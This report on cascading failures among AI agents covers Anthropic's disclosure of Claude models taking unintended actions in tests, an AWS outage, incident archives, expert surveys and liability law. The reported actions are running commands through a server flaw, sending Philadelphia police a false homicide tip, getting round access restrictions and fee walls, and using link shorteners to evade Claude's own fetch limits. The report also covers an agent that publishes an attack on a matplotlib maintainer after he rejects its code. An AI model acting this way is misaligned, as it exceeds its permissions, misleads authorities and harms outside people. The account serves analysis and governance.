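The AI company Anthropic disclosed a group of these incidents on 9 October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers actions that its Claude models took in the company's own tests and daily work, so the principal was Anthropic and not a customer. The websites were real, however, and US government agencies ran some of them. Anthropic sorts the actions into four kinds:

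- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

Rijo (2026) adds in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the server belonged to a university and one of the databases to a state agency, which charges for queries. In both cases, the other owner's system failed only in that it carried out a request it should have refused. For a cascade to follow, that system or another would have to act on the result and cause further damage. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". In the link-shortening cases, the limit that failed was Anthropic's own.

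Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence". As the Associated Press explains in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This flaw differs from the one in the heater example, where the retailer never set a limit. Here a limit often existed, but the people who relied on it wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there, which is a comprehension flaw. Persistence also makes the simplest remedy, setting a limit, less effective. If the heater retailer had capped each order at 500, a persistent agent might have placed 40 orders of 500.

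Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also built new monitoring tools, which it says blocked every case it described, and has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that the tools work reliably. Rijo points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs with unintended actions. Readers therefore cannot estimate from the disclosure how often these failures happen.

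### A false tip about a murder

The best-documented of these cases began on 18 July 2026, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the tip form and claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site contained no description of the killer.

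Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of the flaw. The company had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log into accounts, give out personal data or send anything "destructive", but had not forbidden submitting forms. The heater retailer had left out a limit in much the same way. Whoever wrote "destructive" may have expected it to cover lying to homicide detectives, but a model could interpret the word more narrowly, since a tip doesn't delete or break anything.

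A list of banned actions was also a weak safeguard for this task, because nobody can foresee everything a visitor might be able to do on a randomly selected page. A rule that let the model read any page but required a person's approval before it sent anything would have covered the tip form, even if nobody had anticipated one.

The flaw reached another owner's system as soon as Claude submitted the form. After Anthropic contacted the police, they found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. No detective acted on the tip, and it caused no other system to fail.

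Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). This was 81 days after the tip was sent, and for the first 72 of those days neither organisation knew anything had happened. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

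The spam label contained the failure and probably helped to hide it. A detective who followed up the tip might have discovered that no witness existed, but nobody had a reason to look at it once the website set it aside. The label is also weak evidence that the site could recognise a false tip. Spam filters generally look for signs of junk mail and cannot check whether a witness saw anything, so they might let through a false tip with different wording or block an honest one.

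Even without the label, a person would have read the tip next, so a cascade would have required an automated system. Suppose a police force used an agent to rank old cases by the number of recent tips, and a laboratory's agent scheduled DNA tests according to that ranking. One invented tip could then delay the tests in another case before any detective had read the tip.

The tip passes the but-for test for an accident, since a ban on submitting forms would have prevented the tip if Claude had obeyed the ban. The result of the risk test is less reassuring, because correcting the instruction in the Philadelphia test would not have prevented a separate incident reported by the Associated Press, in which a Claude model submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

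### Looking for a second failure

More serious cases came from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic (2026) described four incidents in which a Claude model got into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a series of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which nine of 43 runs affected real people and organisations. In one of the four incidents, other owners' systems picked up something the model had published, which exposed them to harm. This was arguably a second step, but the same agent exploited the result, so the failure did not pass from one independent agent to another.

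A case from February 2026 looks more like a chain. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, an account named MJ Rathbun searched other people's software projects for bugs to fix and proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, identified the account as an AI agent. He declined the change because the issue was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent then published a blog post attacking him.

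Shambaugh described the episode on his blog, and the news site Ars Technica published an article about it on 13 February. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. Ars Technica retracted it, and the site's *Editor's Note* (2026) said an AI tool had generated the quotations. Publishing them breached the site's written policy. A review of recent work found no other cases.

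Within days, two AI systems with different owners had wronged Shambaugh, the second in an article about the first. The agent's post caused the false quotations only in the sense that Ars Technica would have had no such story to cover without it. The same is true of Shambaugh's refusal of the code and his blog post, and nobody would call either the source of the failure.

In a cascade, the second system goes wrong by acting on what the first one did, which apparently did not happen here. Techdirt notes that the quotations came from a different AI tool, and Shambaugh said the article presented them as coming from his blog. The false quotations did not come from false statements in the agent's post.

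The case is better described as two delegation failures with a common subject, because the agent contributed very little to the second failure beyond giving Ars Technica something to cover. If a human programmer had written the attack and it had attracted as much attention, Ars Technica could have covered it with the same tool and printed the same kind of invented quotations. If the agent had accepted the refusal politely, Ars Technica would not have published this article, but the tool could still have invented quotations for the next one.

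A strange incident may lead journalists to write quickly and make mistakes. But if that were enough to make the incident the start of a cascade, almost any failure that makes the news could qualify, and the term would no longer distinguish errors that spread from errors that people write about.

The case is more informative about what stops a failure. Shambaugh's refusal kept the agent's code out of matplotlib but had no effect on the blog, where the agent could publish without asking him. He discovered the false quotations because he read the article and knew what he had written. The heater supplier is in a worse position, because nothing in its own memory or records could show that the retailer's sales data were wrong.

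### An outage that spread through a shared service

On 19 and 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power and storage to other companies, disrupted websites and apps around the world. No AI agent was involved. Amazon's public summary traces the fault to the automation that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in northern Virginia. One program draws up plans for these addresses, and several copies of a second program apply them. The failure developed as follows:

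1. One copy ran unusually late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, and it did not check again.
2. Another copy applied a much newer plan and then began to delete old ones.
3. The late copy replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which left the database with no addresses at all.

Software that needed the database could no longer find it, and engineers had to repair the damage by hand because the automation could not. By then, Amazon's system for starting new virtual servers, which relied on the same database, had also developed problems that lasted for hours after the database was working again.

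The late copy relied on a check that had been correct but was now out of date. The procurement agent made the same mistake when it checked its spending authority only once, at the start of a long negotiation.

Within Amazon, one service failed because another had, but Amazon had authority over all of them. Its customers suffered something closer to a common-cause failure, because the systems that depended on the database would have failed even if nobody had allowed them to communicate with each other. The outage spread widely because so many firms relied on one supplier, so it provides little evidence about whether one firm's system will act on another's mistake.

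It was also far easier to investigate than a cascade would be. Customers noticed within minutes, and one company had both the records needed to reconstruct the fault and the ability to remove its cause. The company switched off the faulty automation worldwide.

| Case | Flaw | Did it reach another owner? | Did a second system fail because of it? | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia tip | No ban on submitting forms | Yes | No | The website marked it as spam |
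| Claude's access workarounds | The agent got around restrictions | Yes | Only by granting access | Unclear; Anthropic later cut internet access for tests |
| Attack on the matplotlib maintainer | Apparently no effective limit on posts about people | Yes | No; the false quotations were a separate failure | The refusal stopped the code but not the post |
| Amazon outage | A check that was out of date | Yes | Yes, through dependence on a shared service | Engineers repaired the addresses by hand |

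### How incident collections file these cases

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI, which researchers use to count and compare incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, lists the false quotations as Incident 1392, under a title about Ars Technica's retraction. The agent's attack on Shambaugh appears in the attached press coverage. For instance, Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026) mentions the attack as the subject of the retracted article.

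The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a similar monitor. The AI-generated summary in its entry *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) covers the false quotations, the retraction and the reporter's dismissal, but omits the agent's earlier post.

Treating the two failures separately is defensible here, because they probably were separate. But the same format would describe a real cascade poorly, because each entry covers one event and its harm, while a cascade consists of several events at different firms. In the heater case, a journalist might report the retailer's 20,000 unwanted heaters as an AI mistake. The supplier's bankruptcy might appear in the business pages with no mention of AI, and the lender's loss might not be reported at all. An archive that relied on this coverage would record only one minor incident.

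Researchers at MIT run an AI Incident Tracker, which classifies cases from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and by cause. Its categories come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which has a heading for multi-agent risks. That label can help a researcher find possible cascades, but it does not record which system acted on which output. The classification by cause includes whether a human or an AI system was responsible and whether the harm was intended. It is hard to give a single answer for a whole cascade, because responsibility and intent can differ at every step.

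Counts also depend on what is being counted. The database lists four reports under Incident 1392, so the same episode could count as four reports, one incident or two failures. A rising total may mean that agents are failing more often, that journalists are writing about them more or that archivists are splitting events into more entries. The total would not show whether failures are spreading from one owner's systems to another's.

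To document a cascade, an archive would need to link its entries. Each link would record the two systems and their owners, what passed between them and when, and the evidence that the second system would have acted differently without receiving it. That evidence is the hardest to obtain, but it is needed to distinguish a cascade from unrelated failures that happened close together. Stock exchanges already record much of the other information for trades, which helps explain why investigators could reconstruct the flash crash in such detail.

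Better forms would not capture events that nobody reports. The Philadelphia tip became public 83 days after Claude sent it, and only because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. Until then, no archive based on public reports could have included it.

### What a small number of confirmed cascades would mean

None of the incidents above is a confirmed cascade among AI agents with different owners. If few such cascades are found, they may really be rare, other systems may be stopping them early, or they may be happening where no single firm can see them. How much to worry depends on which explanation is right.

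Cascades are plausibly rare because agents still seem to have few other agents to affect. Few of the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted were deliberately building systems of connected agents, and the agents in the cases above mostly affected web forms, servers, databases and human readers. In the branching model, if an agent's error reaches 0.2 other agents on average and half of them accept it, the rate of spread R is 0.1 and nearly every failure ends where it began. If firms adopt more agents until an error reaches 1.8 others on average, R is 0.9 and the average cascade involves ten systems, even though agents still accept only half the errors that reach them. A good record from the first period, even if accurate, would therefore be a poor guide to the second.

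Only a few cases give direct evidence of early blocking. A spam label stopped the tip, and a maintainer's refusal stopped the code. Neither safeguard was designed to interrupt cascades, and both also slow down honest users, so firms may be tempted to remove such checks as they automate more work. If early blocking explains the small number of cascades, removing these checks could increase the danger even if the agents themselves don't change.

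Some failures may remain unnoticed. The Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that, after the cybersecurity tests, the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the activity either.

The firm that runs the agent can miss incidents as well. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and missed an incident from January 2026 because the search left out some transcripts from tests with internet access. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe as the four it knew about. Few companies could search on that scale. Even a complete transcript contains only what the agent did and what came back to it, so it would not show that a supplier's system acted on the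 agent's message a week later.

Cascades are especially easy to miss because each affected firm has to notice and report its own part. Suppose each firm has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. Out of 100 failures that each involve one firm, about 30 would become public. Out of 100 cascades that each pass through three firms, all three parts would become public in only about three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). An archive would then contain about ten times as many single-firm failures as fully documented cascades, even if the two were equally common.

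The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each firm notices independently. A very damaging cascade would attract attention at every firm it reached, as the flash crash did, so the difficulty of noticing cascades better explains the lack of reported small ones than the lack of reported disasters. But investigators can notice a disaster and still miss its origin. After the heater supplier's bankruptcy, they would find a large order, a loan and too many parts, and might never ask whether the customer's agent had misread its sales data.

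Researchers could distinguish the three explanations by tracing a sample of errors from one firm to another. If cascades are rare, most errors will reach no other agent. If safeguards are stopping cascades, the receiving firms' records will contain many rejected messages. If cascades are going unnoticed, some errors will lead to later actions that neither firm had connected with them. This kind of tracing clarified the Philadelphia case. Anthropic's log showed that an AI model had written the tip, but finding out what happened to it required the police records, which did not indicate that the witness was a machine.

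## Who could act and who is liable

The firm that starts a cascade may not be the one best placed to stop it, and a third firm may end up paying for the damage. In the heater case, the retailer made the first mistake, but the supplier could have caught it with a phone call, and the software vendor could have built an order limit into every agent it sold.

### What experts expect and whom they hold responsible

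Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. One of the 24 kinds was "multi-agent risks", in which 109 of the experts said they had expertise.

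For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, asked them "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the five years to 2030. They answered once assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that companies and governments would take cost-effective ones.

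Experts did not consider multi-agent risks among the five most severe. Their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from these risks was between 5 and 10 per cent with cost-effective measures, since the estimate for every risk was at least 5 per cent and only five other risks exceeded 10 per cent. Without such measures, the average estimate was probably no higher than about 20 per cent, because the largest reductions that Saeri and colleagues report are about 10 percentage points.

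These figures refer to enormous harms. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. That dollar threshold is over 200 times Knight Capital's loss, which would count as "severe", one level down. The heater supplier's bankruptcy would probably be "substantial" at most.

No one can extract an estimate for cascades from the ratings either, because experts gave a single set of ratings for a description that also covered conflict and collusion between agents, new weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and several other problems. An expert worried about price-fixing and one worried about runaway orders could have given the same answer.

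The experts' written comments suggest that they had different things in mind. One pictured 100 or 200 linked agents on several continents that nobody could audit. Another feared very capable agents that coordinate faster than people can intervene. A third described tutoring agents in schools that repeat and reinforce each other's errors, which is the closest of the three to a cascade. A fourth doubted that the category was a separate risk and called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks". An expert who agreed might have counted a case like the heater cascade under "lack of capability or robustness" or "competitive dynamics", which the experts rated separately.

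Saeri and colleagues stress that the estimates summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. They note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Other specialists seem to share the concern about multi-agent systems. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranked research areas by importance and tractability, and placed work on multi-agent interactions consistently high. Neither survey offers evidence of how often cascades happen.

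The broad description comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that other publications have described. Its compilers had trouble merging the existing classifications because some categories were broad, such as "diffusion of responsibility", where Critch and Russell place the flash crash, and others were narrow, such as "noisy training data". They therefore built two classifications, one by cause and one by subject. The first version, from 2024, had 23 subject headings, none of them for multi-agent risks. The compilers added one in 2025, the same year Hammond and colleagues published a taxonomy with many of the same items. By the time of the Delphi report, the repository covered 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Its headings cover risks that people have written about, whether or not those risks have caused harm.

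The experts also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each risk. They considered developers of general-purpose AI models highly or primarily responsible for nearly all the risks, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings for most of them. They gave members of the public who suffer the effects low to moderate ratings.

In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "responsibility" combined an actor's obligation to address a risk, its capability to do so and its causal influence on the harm. In a cascade, these can belong to different parties. The retailer's missing limit had the most causal influence, but the vendor was more capable of addressing the risk because it could add a limit for all its customers at once. A regulator might have an obligation to act even if it did not contribute to the harm.

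The seven roles also describe an actor's position in the AI supply chain rather than in the sequence of events that led to the harm. The retailer and the supplier both count as deployers, so we cannot tell from the ratings which of them should have done more.

The experts disagreed about the responsibility of companies that provide computing power and networks. One considered these companies highly responsible for multi-agent risks, because agents' requests pass through their servers and the companies could require authentication. Authentication might stop impostors, but it would not stop the heater order, which came from an agent with real authority. Saeri and colleagues think more data would not resolve this disagreement, because it depends on how much weight people give distant causes compared with immediate ones.

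### How far each firm's controls reach

In an August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute classify deployments into three tiers by who can control them. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and agree on its rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

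The following table applies the tiers to cases described earlier. The choice of controls is partly an inference from those cases.

| Tier | Example | Controls on a spreading failure | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | A retailer's own forecasting, purchasing and delivery agents | Pause every agent, restore an earlier state, check the result against the original task | The retailer |
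| Federated | An exchange or marketplace where many firms' agents trade | Pause trading, hold unusual orders, require checks before a deal becomes final | The operator, within rules that the members have accepted |
| Open | An agent that visits strangers' websites | Restrict one's own agent, filter what arrives, adopt common standards for identifying agents | Each firm for its own systems; governments and standards bodies for common rules |

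A firm still controls its own agent in all three tiers, so a retailer can always set an order limit. Outside the singular tier, however, the firm can no longer stop an error that has already left its systems. Reid and colleagues discuss one option for open environments, which is to restrict what the agent may do there, for example by requiring approval before it sends anything.

This classification explains some differences that Critch and Krueger's count of humans and systems does not. During the flash crash, the futures and stock markets both had trading programs from many owners, so both belong in the multi/multi cell. But a single exchange could pause trading in E-mini futures, while no single exchange could pause all trading in shares. Two markets with the same number of firms can therefore need very different remedies. Firms can also move from the open tier to the federated tier by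 signing an agreement, without changing in number.

A tier may describe only part of a cascade, because one cascade can pass through all the tiers. For example, an error might start among a retailer's own agents, reach a supplier through a marketplace, and then reach a lender that never joined the marketplace. Authority to stop a system is also of little use if the people who hold it can't act quickly. Knight Capital had full control over its faulty program and still took 45 minutes to stop it.

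Reid and colleagues' framework covers only interactions between two or more agents, so it leaves out the hospitals that share one scheduling system. It also excludes cases where a human principal breaks the agreed rules. If suppliers agree to hold unusual orders and one secretly skips the hold to win business, the framework does not cover that failure, even though competition encourages failures of this kind.

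For somebody trying to stop a cascade, sorting cases by how far a firm's control reaches is more useful than sorting them by the number of principals. The number of principals indicates how many interests may conflict, but a firm needs to know which errors it can recall on its own and whose help it needs with the rest. Neither scheme identifies the initial flaw, which can be the same in every tier.

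### How courts divide a chain of harm

If firms that lost money in a cascade sue for negligence, a court considers whether the defendant's carelessness was a factual cause of the harm, whether harm of that kind was foreseeable and whether a later act broke the chain of causation. If several parties are liable, the court also has to divide the loss among them. The heater supplier, however, would start with its contract rather than a negligence claim.

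If the order for 20,000 heaters is binding, the retailer owes damages for cancelling it, whether or not it was careless. It might argue that the order was a mistake. English courts generally accept this only if the mistake concerned the terms of the contract and the other side knew about it. That would not help the retailer, because the order stated the quantity its agent had calculated, and only the demand figure behind it was wrong. US courts can also release a party if the other side had reason to know of a basic mistake. The supplier arguably had reason to know, because it had six years of orders for about 500 heaters on file.

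In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract. A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut one of its programs off from outside prices. Quoine's system then treated some customers' accounts as short of collateral and bought ether for them at about 250 times the market rate from a trading program belonging to another firm, B2C2. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

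The court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and believed, and found he had not known of any mistake. It ruled that the trades stood and that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. An operator in the federated tier therefore needs to write its power to cancel trades into the rules before anything goes wrong.

The judges relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, which meant that its programmer had fixed its responses in advance. Nobody fixes in advance how a language-model agent will respond to an order for 20,000 heaters. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that courts should judge an AI system's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, instead of looking for intentions, and should hold the people and companies behind it responsible. By that standard, the retailer's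 case looks weak, because a careful firm would probably have set a limit.

The lender and the parts makers have no contract with the retailer, so they would have to sue it for negligence. Courts normally use the but-for test for factual cause, and the missing limit meets it because the losses would not have happened if the limit had been set. Since *The Wagon Mound* (1961), English courts have also asked whether the kind of damage was foreseeable, though nobody needs to have foreseen the exact sequence of events. A retailer can easily foresee that a supplier will buy parts to fill a large order, but it is less obvious that it should foresee a lender's loss.

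A later act can break the chain of causation if it is a free and deliberate choice, but an ordinary reaction to the defendant's mistake usually doesn't. If a manager at the supplier suspects that the retailer's order is wrong and acts on it anyway, the retailer could argue that this choice caused everything that followed. That argument would be harder to make about an agent that accepts every valid order within seconds. If courts see it that way, automation could make the first firm liable for more of the resulting harm than if people had made each decision. The retailer's best reply may be that nobody could foresee how another firm's language model would respond. No settled line of cases resolves this.

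The biggest obstacle for the lender and the parts makers is that courts in England and most of the United States rarely award damages for negligence that costs someone money without injuring a person or damaging property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor carelessly cut the power cable to an English factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit on metal it could not melt while the power was off. German courts also generally deny such claims. French law has no general bar, but the claimant must show that the loss was certain and direct.

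Nearly all the losses in the heater cascade are financial, so the lender and the parts makers would probably recover nothing from the retailer in London or New York, though they might have a case in Paris. They could still claim from the supplier under their own contracts, but would have to share whatever is left after its bankruptcy with its other creditors. Where the law bars claims for purely financial loss outside a contract, a firm that passes on an error pays for its own broken contracts but for little of the damage further along the cascade. That weakens its reason to be careful, much as in Kunreuther and Heal's game.

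When courts do compensate a loss, they may find several parties at fault. Suppose the surplus parts overfill the supplier's warehouse and contribute to a fire that does $1 million of damage. A court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the retailer, 25 per cent to the supplier and 15 per cent to the maker of the AI model. The supplier bears its own share and can claim $750,000. Under joint and several liability, the usual rule in England and Germany, it can collect the full $750,000 from the retailer, which must then try to recover $150,000 from the model's maker. Under proportionate liability, which many US states use in some form, the retailer owes $600,000. If the maker cannot pay its $150,000, the retailer bears that loss under joint and several liability, and the supplier bears it under proportionate liability.

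Holding the model's maker liable would be difficult. The maker supplied a general-purpose model, and the retailer or its software vendor decided to let that model place orders without a limit. The maker's contract with them probably restricts its liability, and it has no contract with the supplier.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Only individuals can claim under it. They can claim for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless, but not for purely financial losses or for damage to property they use only for business. Someone whose home burned down because of a defective AI system could therefore claim, but the bankrupt heater supplier could not. The European Commission proposed separate rules on fault-based liability for AI but withdrew them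 in 2025.

Noam Kolt (2025) suggests in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, may work badly for AI agents that make opaque decisions at great speed and scale. If so, liability has to work through firms, by making careless delegation expensive for them. It can do this only for losses that courts will compensate. Court cases are a poor record of how often cascades happen, because firms that catch an error have no reason to sue and many others settle privately.

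### The EU's first cases under the AI Act

Regulators can act without waiting for an injured firm to sue. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and the Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. The first major test of this power concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into outside organisations' systems during evaluations.

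*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the two had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Commission's AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

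The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. It was still assessing the companies' replies as of 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". Although the agents did reach real systems, the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape from a closed test hardly fits that definition.

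The Commission has a better argument under the duty to assess risks, which covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so the outcome may depend on which models the companies were testing.

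Even if the Commission wins, the result would cover only part of a cascade, because these duties fall on the model's maker. They would not require the heater retailer to set an order limit or the supplier to question a strange order, and a fine would not compensate either of them. The Commission's requests for information may be more useful to researchers than the fines if it publishes what it learns, because the companies hold the logs of what their agents did.
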